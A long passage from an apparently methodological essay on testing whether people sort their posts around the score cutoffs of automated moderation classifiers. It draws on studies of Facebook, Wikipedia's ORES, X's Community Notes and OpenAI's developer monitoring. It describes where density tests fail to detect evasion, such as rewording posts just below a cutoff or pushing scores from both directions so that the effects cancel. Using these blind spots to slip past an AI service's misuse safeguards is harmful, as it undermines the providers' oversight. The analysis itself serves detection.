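Fitzgerald recommends asking independent experts to choose ε for each study, so that researchers can't pick a value that suits their results. A provider could instead calculate ε from p, the share of posts just above the cutoff that it is willing to let slip below. If the posts that slip below spread evenly over the window, ε is (1 + p)/(1 − p). An ε of 1.5 would allow a fifth of the posts just above the cutoff to slip below it, which is probably far too many for a service that blocks dangerous requests.

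The 45 density jumps that Fitzgerald re-examined came from 36 publications in three leading political science journals. Most of the running variables were vote shares, and the median sample had 1,450 units. As noted earlier, a 50 percent jump (an ε of 1.5) could not be ruled out in over 44 percent of these cases. This failure rate falls below 5 percent only if a researcher treats a 350 percent jump as negligible. Hartman had earlier found a failure rate of 35 percent among 20 sets of election results, although the standard test found a significant jump in only one of them.

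A small sample can fail an equivalence test even when there is no step, so failing the test doesn't show manipulation. In the 2024 abstract, Fitzgerald takes the failures to imply that meaningful manipulation "is still widespread", which doesn't follow. The abstract of the February 2025 version of *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design* claims only that many studies can't rule out meaningful manipulation, which the results support. This version also adds a bootstrap method for data with groups of related units, such as posts from the same account.

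Fitzgerald also has some direct evidence of jumps. The average size of the 45 jumps, ignoring direction, was equivalent to a 26 percent increase. But this average gives more weight to more precise estimates, so a few very large datasets may dominate it.

In slides from June, Fitzgerald (2025) compares the two kinds of test. In about 27 percent of cases, the standard test found no significant jump, but the equivalence test could not rule out a large one. In another 18 percent, the standard test found a significant jump that the equivalence test showed to be smaller than 50 percent. A large platform is likely to face the second situation, because with billions of posts, even a tiny irregularity at the cutoff will almost always be statistically significant.

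### Why every test must assume some smoothness

Density tests also have a limit that more data cannot remove, because at any sample size some slopes are too steep to distinguish from a step. Suppose one density drops from 0.60 to 0.50 at exactly 0.80, and another makes the same drop along a slope that begins at 0.80 and ends one billionth of a point higher. The second density has no step, so a density test should not reject it. But in a sample of 100,000 posts, the chance that any post falls on the slope is only about 6 in 100,000. The two densities therefore produce practically identical samples, and any test that detects the step 80 percent of the time will also raise a false alarm about 80 percent of the time on the slope.

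Bertanha and Moreira (2016) study this problem in general in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*. If distributions without an effect can come arbitrarily close to every distribution with one, no test can detect the effect more often than it raises false alarms. They trace the idea to a 1956 result by Bahadur and Savage about testing whether a population's mean is zero. Their applications include regression discontinuity designs and bunching at a single exact value. The steep-slope example extends the argument to a step in the density.

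Equivalence tests have the same problem. Doubling a smooth density over one billionth of a point beside the cutoff would create a large step that no realistic sample would reveal. Without some limit on how abruptly a density can change, data cannot show that a step exists or that it is small.

Bertanha and Moreira conclude that valid tests in regression discontinuity designs become possible again if the researcher limits how sharply the average outcome can vary on either side of the cutoff. Density tests rely on a similar limit. McCrary assumes that the density has three continuous and bounded derivatives everywhere except at the cutoff, which rules out infinitely sharp bends. But the assumption doesn't put a number on the bounds, so an analyst can't use it to work out how many posts are enough.

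Slopes a billionth wide are unrealistic, but milder bends in the density matter when the step is small. The formula 75/θ² assumes that a straight line fits the density well on each side of the cutoff. Even for the smooth bell curve in McCrary's larger simulation, the automatic bandwidth gave an average error almost two-thirds the size of a 1 percent step. To detect a step that small, a provider therefore needs to know the shape of the innocent distribution very well, however much traffic it has.

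### When any of several scores can trigger a flag

If a density test is run on each of thirteen category scores, as in OpenAI's moderation endpoint, and the tests are independent with a 5 percent false alarm rate each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 49 percent. Dividing the 5 percent by thirteen, the simplest correction, raises the sample needed for 80 percent power from 75/θ² to about 134/θ². Testing each score across all posts also weakens the evidence, because some posts will be flagged whatever that score is. If a post already counts as hate speech, for example, its author gains nothing by lowering only its violence score.

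Another option is to combine the scores into a single number, the distance to the nearest point where the decision would change, with a minus sign for posts that aren't flagged. Take a service with only two categories, violence and harassment, both with a cutoff of 0.80. On a graph with one score on each axis, the unflagged posts fill a square. The boundary between flagged and unflagged posts consists of two edges that meet at the corner (0.80, 0.80):

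- A post that scores 0.78 for violence and 0.30 for harassment is unflagged and lies 0.02 from the violence edge.
- A post that scores 0.83 and 0.10 is flagged and lies 0.03 from the same edge.
- A post that scores 0.83 and 0.90 must lower both scores to pass. Its nearest boundary point is the corner, about 0.10 away.

The analyst then runs an ordinary density test on the distances from all the categories together. Pooling them can hide sorting. Suppose users who write about violence check their drafts privately and send only those that pass, which leaves too few posts just above the violence cutoff. Users flagged for harassment keep resending the same post, and the provider logs every attempt, which leaves too many posts just above the harassment cutoff. If the two effects are equally large, they cancel, and the density of the pooled distances shows no step at the cutoff.

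*Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (Bugni, Crippa and Restrepo, 2026) gives a mathematical example in which the density jumps at almost every point of the boundary, upwards along one half and downwards along the other. But the density of the distance to the boundary is continuous, so a test based on distance can't detect the jumps, however large the sample.

Their own test extends Bugni and Canay's count of the units nearest the cutoff, and it keeps track of where along the boundary each unit lies. It has three steps:

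1. Select the q units closest to the boundary, and record which side each is on.
2. Project each unit onto the boundary by finding its nearest boundary point. Group these points into clusters with k-means, a standard method that puts nearby points together. Do this for every number of clusters from 1 to q.
3. In each cluster, count the units on the flagged side. Without a step, about half should be there. Measure the imbalance as √(number of units in the cluster) × |share flagged − ½|, and take the largest value across all the clusters.

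To estimate how large this value could be by chance, the analyst replaces the recorded sides with fair coin tosses thousands of times, keeps the clusters the same, and recalculates the largest imbalance each time. The test rejects continuity at the 5 percent level if the observed value exceeds 95 percent of the simulated ones. This procedure accounts for the search through many overlapping clusters.

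In the two-category example, suppose q is 400 and the nearest posts divide as follows:

| Nearest edge | Not flagged | Flagged | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 140 | 60 | 2.83 |
| Harassment | 60 | 140 | 2.83 |
| Both together | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The pooled count is even, but within each edge, an imbalance of 2.83 is 5.7 standard deviations from an even split. A fair coin would produce an imbalance at least that large less than once in fifty million tries, which is strong enough evidence even after allowing for all the clusters. If the splits were 120 to 80 and 80 to 120, each edge would be only 2.8 standard deviations from even. That would be significant in a test of one edge chosen in advance, but probably not after a search through 400 groupings.

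A post that scores high in one category often scores close to zero in most others, as the war film frame in OpenAI's guide does. This suits the method, because the projected points should then fall into groups, roughly one per category. Categories that often occur together, such as violence and graphic violence, will be harder to separate. The analyst must also decide whether a difference of 0.01 means the same in every category, because the distances between points depend on that choice.

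Bugni and colleagues compared their test with a one-cluster version, which amounts to a count based on distance. They simulated samples of 500 to 5,000 units, each with two scores, and made 4 percent of the units manipulators. When the manipulators were all near one small part of the boundary, the full test had very high power and the one-cluster version had less. When they were spread along both edges on the same side, the one-cluster version did slightly better. When they were on opposite sides of the two edges, the one-cluster version had no power, while the full test still detected them at a good rate.

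The main weakness is that q stays fixed as the sample grows, so extra traffic brings the selected posts closer to the boundary but does not increase their number. Suppose q is 200, the largest value that Bugni and colleagues used, and every category has a 10 percent step in the same direction. The expected split is 105 to 95, and even a simple count of all 200 posts at the 5 percent level would detect the step only about 11 percent of the time. A count needs about 31/θ² units in total for 80 percent power, or 3,100 for a 10 percent step. An analyst with millions of posts could choose a larger q, but Bugni and colleagues leave how to choose it to future work. As with Bugni and Canay's test, too large a q makes ordinary slopes look like steps, as happened in the simulations when Bugni and colleagues selected 200 units from a sample of 500.

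Their real examples show the same difficulty. One uses a Chinese health survey and the standard medical definition of high blood pressure, which works like a two-category flag because a person meets it if either of two readings reaches its cutoff. Among 33,495 people, the test found no sign of a step for any q from 20 to 200. Another example, a Chilean rule for identifying low-performing schools, uses seven variables, which is closer to OpenAI's thirteen. With only 2,039 schools, the test found little evidence of a step when q was small and strong evidence when q was larger. Bugni and colleagues take this as strong evidence overall. A larger q gives the test more power, but it also includes schools further from the boundary, so part of the imbalance may come from ordinary slopes in the density.

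Samiahulin (2026) prevents cancellation differently in *Global Testing in Multivariate Regression Discontinuity Designs*, posted in February, six months earlier. The method first uses random forests, which average many decision trees, to estimate whether the density jumps up or down at each part of the boundary. Wherever it jumps down, the analyst reverses the sign of the distance so all the jumps point the same way. The analyst then runs a single density test on the adjusted distances to check for a step. In the two-category example, reversing the signs along the violence edge would turn the even split of 200 to 200 into 280 to 120.

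This method needs only the direction of each jump, not its size, so rough estimates in the first stage can be enough. But if many of the directions are wrong, some jumps will still cancel and the test will lose power. The analyst should estimate the directions from different posts than those used in the final test. Otherwise, the method would align random fluctuations as well as real jumps, and noise alone could produce an apparent jump at the cutoff.

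Bugni and colleagues describe their test as the first for boundaries of any general shape, although Samiahulin had already proposed one for a wide range of shapes. Samiahulin's approach has an advantage for a provider with a lot of traffic, because the final test can use every post within its bandwidth and so can gain power as the sample grows. Bugni and colleagues' test is simpler to check, because it needs no density estimates and its clusters show which part of the boundary is out of balance.

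## Jumps at a cutoff that evasion did not cause

A density test can detect a jump at the cutoff, but not its cause. Besides evasion, a jump can come from rounding, quirks of the classifier, gaps in the records, a second rule at the same score, or flags that change what people post afterwards. Some of these jumps are easy to mistake for evasion, while others go in the opposite direction and can hide it.

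### When a flag changes later scores

A provider studying accounts rather than posts needs one score per account. The highest score among an account's posts is an obvious choice because it reaches the cutoff only if the service has flagged the account at least once. But if a flag changes what the account posts next, the highest score depends partly on the flag.

Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, worked out the consequences for hospitals, where software scores patients repeatedly and alerts staff when a score reaches a cutoff. In the model, each patient is scored twice and the cutoff is zero. X is the first score, and Z is what the second would be without an earlier alert. If X is zero or above, staff intervene and the second score falls by K, to Z − K.

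Suppose that X and Z are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, so each has a density of 1/2. A patient's highest score is just below zero if X is just below zero and Z is lower, or if Z is just below zero and X is lower. Each case adds 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 to the density, so the density of the highest score just below the cutoff is 1/2.

Just above zero, patients whose second score is the higher one still contribute 1/4, because their first score triggered no alert. For patients whose first score is just above zero, the alert lowers the second score, so the first remains the highest whenever Z is below K. The probability of that is (1 + K)/2, and these patients contribute (1 + K)/4. The density just above the cutoff is therefore

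(1 + K)/4 + 1/4 = (2 + K)/4.

If K is 0.5, the density is 0.625 above the cutoff and 0.5 below it, an upward jump of 25 percent without manipulation. If staff had not intervened, the extra patients would have had a second score between 0 and 0.5, and their highest score would have been further above the cutoff.

Hait doesn't discuss content moderation, so applying the model to it is an inference. Suppose a service suspends an account at its first flagged post. The account never makes a second post, so its first score stays its highest. This matches K = 1, which pushes every possible second score below zero. The density above the cutoff is then 0.75, a jump of 50 percent.

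Most accounts post more than twice and cross the cutoff less easily. If an account would make n posts with independent scores, and each has a probability F of scoring below the cutoff, suspension at the first flag makes the ratio of the density just above the cutoff to the density just below it

(1 + F + F² + … + Fⁿ⁻¹) / (n × Fⁿ⁻¹).

With two posts and F = 1/2, this ratio is 1.5, as in Hait's model. In the invented set of 10,000 posts, F is about 0.96, so the density jumps by 2 percent at the cutoff for accounts that would make two posts and by about 50 percent for those that would make twenty. For accounts that would make fifty, it more than triples.

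Taking the highest score does not create the jump by itself. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) simulates researchers who try eight analyses and report one. The density of reported results jumps at the significance cutoff if they report the first statistically significant result, but not if they always report the largest of the eight.

The problem remains even if an account's posts resemble one another, as they probably do. Hait also analyses correlated scores that follow bell curves, with the cutoff at the average. If an alert lowers the second score by one standard deviation, the formula gives a jump of 34 percent when the two scores are unrelated and 45 percent when their correlation is 0.8.

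These jumps make θ positive and evasion makes it negative, so an analyst is unlikely to confuse them, but the two effects can cancel. With K = 0.5, if one in ten of the accounts just above the cutoff had kept their highest score just below it, both densities would be 0.5625 and the step would vanish. With suspension at the first flag, one in six could do this without leaving a step.

A flag might also raise later scores, which would make K negative. A user angered by the flag may post something worse, or an account-level classifier may count earlier flags as a sign of risk. With K = −0.5, the density just above the cutoff is 0.375, 25 percent lower than just below it, and an analyst could easily mistake this drop for evasion.

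If scores rise after a flag for some accounts and fall for others, the density may have no step at the cutoff. In the model with uniform scores, only the average of K affects the density, so there is no step if K is equally likely to be 1 or −1. A comparison of patients on either side of the cutoff can still be badly wrong. In one of Hait's examples, an alert lowers the risk of a bad outcome by four percentage points, but the comparison shows an increase of one point. When feedback moves scores in only one direction, a perfectly continuous density rules out this error. Hait has not shown that balanced feedback occurs in any real hospital.

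The study that prompted Hait's work shows how hard it is to rule out feedback. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) evaluated an alert at Stanford Hospital. Software scored patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerted staff at 65. Using each patient's highest score, Gallo and colleagues estimated that the alert reduced emergencies such as transfers to intensive care by 10.4 percentage points. They acknowledged that alerts could change later scores, but McCrary's test showed no sign of manipulation.

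The test had little data near the cutoff, with 603 patients within 7 points below it and 350 within 7 points above. If the test used that window, its standard error was about 0.15, and it would have detected a 25 percent jump only about one time in three. Gallo and colleagues also found almost no delay between a patient's first score of 65 or more and their highest score. But an alert that lowered later scores would also produce short delays, because the first score above the cutoff would remain the highest.

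A provider can check for feedback by testing each account's first score, which no flag has yet affected. Hait recommends a similar comparison for evaluating alerts. If the highest scores show a jump and the first scores don't, feedback is a likely cause. But first scores can't show evasion that people learn from a flag. A test on all individual posts includes later behaviour and avoids the jump that comes from keeping only the highest score.

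### Rounding and heaps

*When Can We Ignore Measurement Error in the Running Variable?* (2021) distinguishes grouping, where one rounding rule applies to every unit, from heaping, where different units follow different rules. Grouping is easy to notice, and Frandsen and others have designed tests for it. With heaping, most scores may look continuous while a minority pile up at round values. This could happen if one of a service's apps logged scores to two decimals and the others logged every digit.

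Suppose a fifth of the posts come from the app that rounds, and the true density is flat. The posts it logs as exactly 0.80 form a heap at the cutoff. If the service flags scores of 0.80 or above, the heap counts as flagged. With McCrary's weights and a bandwidth of 0.05, the estimated density is then about 27 percent higher above the cutoff than below it, and θ is 0.24. If the service flags only scores greater than 0.80, the same heap counts as unflagged, θ is −0.24, and the result suggests evasion.

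Rounding has caused false alarms in research on p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until its p-value falls below a cutoff, usually 0.05. In *Detecting p-hacking*, Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2019) ran a density test at 0.05 on published p-values from six disciplines. Many papers had rounded their p-values to two decimals, which left a heap at exactly 0.05. They found a significant jump in four disciplines. After they added random noise to spread each heap over the values it could have come from, only biology still had a significant jump. Even that jump may come from rounding, since they found that the noise doesn't remove every jump that rounding creates.

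Adjusting for rounding does not remove all such jumps. Kranz and Pütz (2022), in *Methods Matter*, made this adjustment to a large collection of economics results. The evidence of p-hacking at the 5 percent threshold disappeared for studies that compare changes over time between groups, but remained for studies that use instrumental variables, another common method for estimating causal effects.

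A density test can also miss a heap. *Heaping-Induced Bias in Regression-Discontinuity Designs* (Barreca, Lindo and Waddell, 2011) discusses a study of babies who weighed about 1,500 grams at birth. Some hospitals give extra care to babies below that cutoff. The recorded weights have large heaps at 1,500 grams and 1,503 grams (53 ounces), at or just above the cutoff, but the study's density test showed no significant jump.

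Barreca and colleagues reproduced the problem with 10,000 simulated units spread between −100 and 100, a fifth of them at multiples of ten. In a histogram with one-unit bars, the bar at the cutoff was more than three times as tall as its neighbours, but McCrary's density test found no significant jump except at bandwidths between 5 and 10. They explain that the test is good at finding a shift across many values, whereas a heap is a spike at a single value.

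Heaps at round values matter because the units in them may be unusual. Precise scales cost more, so a baby with a round recorded weight may be more likely to come from a hospital with fewer resources. Barreca and colleagues recommend drawing a histogram with very narrow bars, comparing the heaped units with their neighbours, and repeating the analysis without the heaped values. A provider can avoid much of this work by logging the unrounded score it used for each decision.

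### Clusters that come from the classifier

Even unrounded scores can cluster. Copies of the same spam message all get the same score, and a classifier that adds up points for a few yes-or-no questions can give only a few totals. A language model that rates content from 0 to 100 may give multiples of 5 or 10 more often than other numbers, as people often do. Services tend to choose round cutoffs, so a cluster can easily fall exactly on the cutoff.

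Providers often calibrate a model by converting its raw output into a probability. If the conversion curve bends sharply at the cutoff, the density jumps there too. Suppose the conversion stretches the scale twice as much just above 0.80 as just below it. Posts above the cutoff then spread over twice the distance, so the density halves and θ is −0.69, even though nobody has reworded a post.

A household poverty score in Chile had a similar fault. The formula that converted estimated income into points made the density jump about every 1,386 points, including at scores that no policy used. One jump, at 11,772 points, was close to the 11,734-point limit for a family benefit, and a density test at that limit found a significant discontinuity. When a researcher converted the points back into estimated income, the discontinuity disappeared.

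A provider can test the model's raw output at the value that corresponds to the cutoff. It can also use the current classifier to score posts written before the service had a cutoff. Their authors had no cutoff to avoid, so a jump at 0.80 in those scores would suggest that the classifier caused it. Removing exact copies before the test would show whether repeated spam is responsible.

### Records with missing posts

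To save space or protect privacy, a service may keep every flagged post but only a sample of the rest. If it keeps one in ten unflagged posts, the density appears ten times as high just above the cutoff as just below it. An analyst would probably notice a jump that large, but a smaller difference in how long the service keeps flagged and unflagged posts could be mistaken for a change in behaviour.

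Archives of published posts have the opposite gap. Suppose a service deletes all posts that score 0.80 or more and restores a third of them after appeals. A researcher who later downloads and scores the public posts will find only a third of the original density just above the cutoff. This makes θ about −1.1, which looks like large-scale evasion.

Research on p-hacking faces the same difficulty, because journals may reject results that are not significant. *Evaluating Public Supports to the Investment Activities of Business Firms* (2020), a review of Italian studies, reports a density jump among published estimates but cautions that the jump does not prove p-hacking.

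The shape of the distribution further from the cutoff can help show whether evasion caused a jump. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (2019) examines test statistics from late-stage trials sponsored by drug companies. Their density jumps at 1.96, the usual threshold for significance. If researchers had nudged results just over the threshold, the density should drop again soon after it. Further tests at 2.01 and 2.46 pointed to a lasting rise, not a narrow spike.

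In a flagging system, missing records should lower the density all the way from the cutoff to 1, whereas small edits to get below the cutoff would leave a shortage that fades at higher scores and an excess below the cutoff. But users who delete or replace their flagged posts, regardless of score, would produce the same pattern as missing records. A more direct check is to have the classifier count the posts in each score range as it scores them. If it counted 540 posts between 0.80 and 0.82 and the archive holds 180, the archive has lost two thirds of them.

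If the chance that a post stays in the archive falls smoothly as its score rises, the distribution changes shape but has no jump, so a density test would not detect the loss. The classifier's count would still reveal it.

### Other rules at the same score

A service may attach several consequences to one score. At 0.80, it might flag a post, stop recommending it, and ask the author to reconsider the wording before publishing. An author who softens the wording in response is doing what the service asked, but the revised post can add to a jump at the cutoff just as an evasive one would.

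A jump may also come from someone else's rule at the same cutoff. If a developer's app blocks posts that score 0.80 or higher and forwards the rest to the provider, the provider will see too few posts above its own 0.80 cutoff, even if nobody edited a post to evade it. Such overlaps are more likely when cutoffs are round numbers. Barreca and colleagues looked at other round birth weights for comparison, and two of them, 1,000 and 2,500 grams, were also medical cutoffs.

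To find such rules, a provider can list everything that happens at the cutoff and when each rule began, and ask its customers about their own filters. It can then check whether the jump began when flagging did or when another rule did, and whether it appears only in traffic from apps that filter posts first. If two rules began on the same day for the same users, the density cannot show which caused the jump.

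## Density evidence from automated moderation on Facebook, Wikipedia and X

Researchers have studied automated cutoffs on Facebook, Wikipedia and X, mainly to learn what crossing the cutoff does. They therefore treated sorting as a possible flaw in their comparisons and wrote little about it. Only the Facebook study reports a density test. No language model provider appears to have published one for its own misuse classifier.

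| | Facebook comments | Wikipedia edits | Community Notes on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who influences the score | The commenter, through wording | The editor, through the content of the edit | Mostly the people who rate the note |
| Who can find out the score | Facebook | Anyone | Anyone with enough computing power |
| Who can find out the cutoff | Facebook | Anyone willing to search technical records | Anyone |
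| Density test | No significant jump, size not given | None reported | None reported, but a histogram shows an irregularity just below the cutoff |

### A null result on Facebook

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023) covers 412 million comments that American adults posted on Facebook from June to August 2022. A classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break the rules against violence and incitement. Above one cutoff, Facebook hid the comment, so other people saw it only if they chose to show all comments. Above a higher cutoff, Facebook deleted the comment and warned its author. If the author had a recent violation, Facebook also blocked them from posting for a day.

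The score alone did not determine whether a comment was deleted. Facebook could delete a comment below the cutoff after a user reported it, and other systems could exempt one above it. The researchers therefore divided the jump in later behaviour at the cutoff by the jump in the probability of deletion. For example, if crossing the cutoff made deletion 50 percentage points more likely and led to 0.06 fewer violations per person, the estimated effect of a deletion would be −0.12 violations per person.

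Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did not consider sorting a credible threat. Users who knew a comment's score before posting could reword the comment until its score fell below the cutoff, but Facebook doesn't show them the score. The researchers ran McCrary's test anyway and report a p-value above 0.05. They don't give the size of the jump in density at the cutoff or its standard error, or say which comments they tested.

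The sample sizes give a rough idea of what such a test could detect. For each user, the researchers took the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a cutoff. The table uses the earlier rule that 80 percent power requires about 75/θ² units on each side of the cutoff. It assumes that the test used these samples with a bandwidth of 0.05, that half the users were on each side, that their scores were independent, and that a straight line fits the density on each side.

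| Cutoff | Users | Number of users | Jump detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | No recent violation | 723,278 | 1.4% |
| Hiding | One recent violation | 126,587 | 3.4% |
| Deletion | No recent violation | 162,149 | 3.0% |
| Deletion | One recent violation | 29,825 | 7.1% |

For users without a recent violation, the test at the deletion cutoff could reliably detect a 3 percent jump in density. A jump of that size would appear if about 1,200 comments, or 1.5 percent of those just above the cutoff, moved just below it. The test would miss a 2 percent jump more than half the time. Halving the bandwidth would raise the reliably detectable jump to about 4.3 percent.

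If the p-value comes from this group, the estimated jump must have been smaller than about 2.1 percent in either direction, and its 95 percent confidence interval can't have extended beyond about 4.3 percent. The null result would then rule out precise evasion by much more than 2 percent of the people just above the cutoff, a far tighter limit than McCrary obtained for the House elections.

But these people were the least likely to evade, because they had no recent violation to learn from. People with a recent violation had more reason to be careful and some experience of what Facebook deletes, but there were so few of them that a test could easily miss a 5 percent jump.

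Using each user's first comment near the cutoff avoids the artificial jump that can appear when analysts use each user's highest score. However, someone who posts a milder version after a deletion appears in this sample only once, with the original score, so the sample can't show rewording after a flag. Facebook users also had no score to check before posting. The density should therefore be smooth whether or not people were adapting.

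The null result is more useful for the researchers' own purpose, because only complete control of a score would invalidate a comparison across the cutoff, as *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) points out. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also found that, before the comment in question, users on the two sides of the cutoff had posted similar numbers of comments and had similar numbers hidden or deleted. A small group of evaders would shift those averages only if they differed greatly from everyone else.

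### Fewer interventions after a deletion

People whose comments scored just below the deletion cutoff posted about 13 comments in the next seven days, and Facebook hid or deleted an average of 0.23 of those comments per person. Among people without a recent violation, deleting a comment reduced the number Facebook later hid or deleted by 0.117 (95 percent confidence interval 0.084 to 0.151) and the number they posted by about 4.6. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on either number.

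People thus changed their behaviour at a cutoff where the density showed no significant step. These findings are compatible because the warning doesn't reveal the comment's score or the cutoff, and scores can fall generally without creating a step in the density.

Some of the drop in interventions probably came from people posting less. If deletion cut the number of comments by 35 percent and the remaining comments were as likely as before to break the rules, interventions would fall by about 0.08, or two thirds of the measured effect. This calculation is rough because the averages describe everyone just below the cutoff, while the estimated effects apply only to people for whom the score determined whether a comment was deleted.

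Over 28 days, deletion reduced interventions by 0.192, while the estimated reduction in comments shrank to about 2 and was no longer significant. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but not from commenting. The figures support this only weakly. The totals are cumulative, so if the first week accounted for 0.117 of the reduction in interventions, the next three added only about 0.025 each. The confidence interval for comments runs from 10 fewer to 6 more, which easily includes the first week's reduction of 4.6. The 28-day estimates also come from a smaller group of 60,175 people.

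The study counts Facebook's interventions rather than actual violations, so even a lasting drop could mean that people either stopped making threats or learned to disguise them.

The results for whole threads suggest that deletion did more than lead people to disguise threats. When Facebook deleted a comment in a thread with no more than 20 earlier comments, it later hid or deleted 0.88 fewer comments by the other participants. These participants received no warning about the deleted comment and saw no trace of it, so they had no new reason to disguise what they wrote. The most likely explanation is that the conversation stayed calmer. The thread results don't show what the people who were warned did.

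### Public scores on Wikipedia

Wikipedia editors can find out much more than Facebook users, because ORES, a machine-learning system that estimates the probability that an edit damages an article, makes its scores public. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020, where volunteers checking recent edits could see coloured flags on those that scored above cutoffs for "maybe", "likely" and "very likely" damaging. A volunteer who agreed with a flag could revert the edit, restoring the earlier version of the page.

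In this study, crossing the lowest flagging cutoff on the English Wikipedia raised an edit's chance of being reverted from about 6 to 17 percent. The chance rose from 25 to 47 percent at the middle cutoff and from 73 to 80 percent at the highest. A vandal would therefore gain most by staying just below the middle cutoff.

Wang and Zhu (2022), in *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, studied the same flags in 17 Wikipedia editions and found much smaller effects. Crossing the highest cutoff raised the chance of a revert by about 3 percentage points, and the effects at the other two cutoffs were close to zero overall. If these estimates are right, editors had little reason to evade a flag.

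A determined vandal on Wikipedia could have controlled almost exactly whether an edit scored above or below a flagging cutoff. ORES lets users change the features of an edit, such as how many rude words it contains, and see how the prediction changes. The cutoffs differed between languages and changed over time, but TeBlunthuis and colleagues could reconstruct them from configuration data and server logs.

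Both teams thought evasion unlikely. TeBlunthuis and colleagues cite the developers of ORES and the flagging tool, who believe evasion is unrealistic and very unlikely to be widespread. Halfaker, a member of that team, helped develop ORES. Wang and Zhu add that bots and people who follow the article may still catch vandalism that evades a flag. These arguments about motive are reasonable, but neither team reports a density test to support them.

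The study had more than enough data for a density test, with 14.2 million edits within 0.03 of the lowest cutoff, 2.3 million near the middle one and 395,000 near the highest. Under the same assumptions as for Facebook, McCrary's test would have 80 percent power against jumps of about 0.3, 0.8 and 2 percent, respectively. In practice it would have less power because one person often makes many similar edits. Ordinary bends in the density can also look like jumps that small.

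The sampling of these edits could create a false jump in density at a cutoff. To keep the dataset manageable, TeBlunthuis and colleagues took at most 5,000 edits from each of many groups, defined partly by whether someone had reverted the edit. This gives reverted edits extra weight, and reverts are more common just above a cutoff. If the sample contained every reverted edit and one in ten of the others, the density would appear to jump by about two thirds at the lowest cutoff even if no editor had sorted around it. The researchers corrected for their sampling with weights, and a density test would have to do the same or use all the edits.

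Wikipedia's page history keeps reverted edits, so a vandal who tries again after a revert leaves both attempts in the data. This kind of rewording produces no step, as in the earlier example of a provider that keeps every attempt. A step would be more likely if vandals tested their edits on ORES before saving them. At the highest cutoff, where bots automatically revert edits in some language editions, a step could also come from vandals avoiding those bots.

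Wang and Zhu compared edits just above and just below the cutoffs and found no detectable differences in the length of the edit or the article, the number of external links in each, or the longest run of repeated characters. They did not compare rude words, which they name elsewhere as one of the features used to make the predictions. A vandal could avoid a flag by replacing an insult with a milder word, without changing any of the features they compared.

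### Community Notes, where other people decide the score

On X, contributors can write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes. An algorithm turns the ratings into a helpfulness score, which is high only if people who usually disagree with each other find the note helpful. X shows a note to everyone when its score reaches 0.4. The cutoff, the code and the ratings are public, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can recalculate the scores.

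Even so, nobody has exact control. A note's author wants a score above 0.4 but can't choose how others will rate the note. The person whose post it corrects wants a score below 0.4 and can also try to influence it. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes an account called Shadow of Ezra that received a note refuting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The account asked its more than 160,000 followers on Telegram to rate the note as unhelpful, and after about a day the note lost its "helpful" status. The request may not have caused this, but people can try to push a score in either direction, so a density test could miss sorting because opposite movements cancel.

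In *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) used the cutoff to study whether people write more notes after X publishes their first one. They report no formal density test, but their counts allow a crude check. Of the first notes from 2024 that scored within 0.05 of the cutoff, 3,007 were below it and 2,992 above. If notes were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least this uneven would occur more than 80% of the time.

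An even split across such a wide window can hide an irregularity close to the cutoff. A histogram in a revised version of the study, with data up to June 2026, shows an anomalous number of notes between 0.39 and 0.40. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues trace this to a tolerance rule in X's system and exclude all notes within 0.01 of the cutoff. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) also excludes scores from 0.39 to 0.40 when it uses the cutoff to study whether authors delete corrected posts.

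Leaving out these notes makes sense for estimating the effect of publication, but it also removes the notes that would be most informative about sorting. An analyst who kept them and ran an automatic density test might mistake X's rule for manipulation. Sample size is also a problem, because with about 3,000 notes on each side of the cutoff, as in the first version, McCrary's test would have 80 percent power only against a jump in density of about 16 percent or more.

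A jump could also come from ratings that arrive after publication. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) describes how X keeps updating a note's status as new ratings come in, so a published note can later disappear. Once X has shown a note to everyone, the note's final score may partly reflect reactions to its publication, much as a patient's later scores in Hait's model reflect an earlier alert. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues used final scores because they lacked the computing power to calculate each note's score at publication.

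The evidence that publication changes behaviour has weakened. In the first version of the study, publishing a person's first note made them 5 percentage points more likely to write another (p = 0.04). The revised estimate is larger, at 9.6 points, but its confidence interval runs from −3.3 to 23.5, so it is no longer statistically significant.

People whose posts receive notes also show no clear response. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) examines 9,218 first corrections and, in one check, compares corrected users with users whose posts had a note that scored at least 0.35 but never appeared. Posting activity did not change significantly after the correction. Facebook deletes the comment and warns its author, which may be why its users reacted more strongly.

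## Developers as the scored party

A company that builds an app on another company's language model can lose access to that model because of what its users type. The provider scores the users' requests but sends the warning to the developer, who may never have read those requests. Developers who train their own models face another kind of cutoff, because some laws apply once training uses more than a stated amount of computation.

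### When users' requests count against the developer

OpenAI began checking developers' traffic for attempts to get hazardous information when it introduced GPT-5. It sorts requests by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk levels gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI doesn't publish the score that makes a request high-risk or how many such requests count as "repeatedly".

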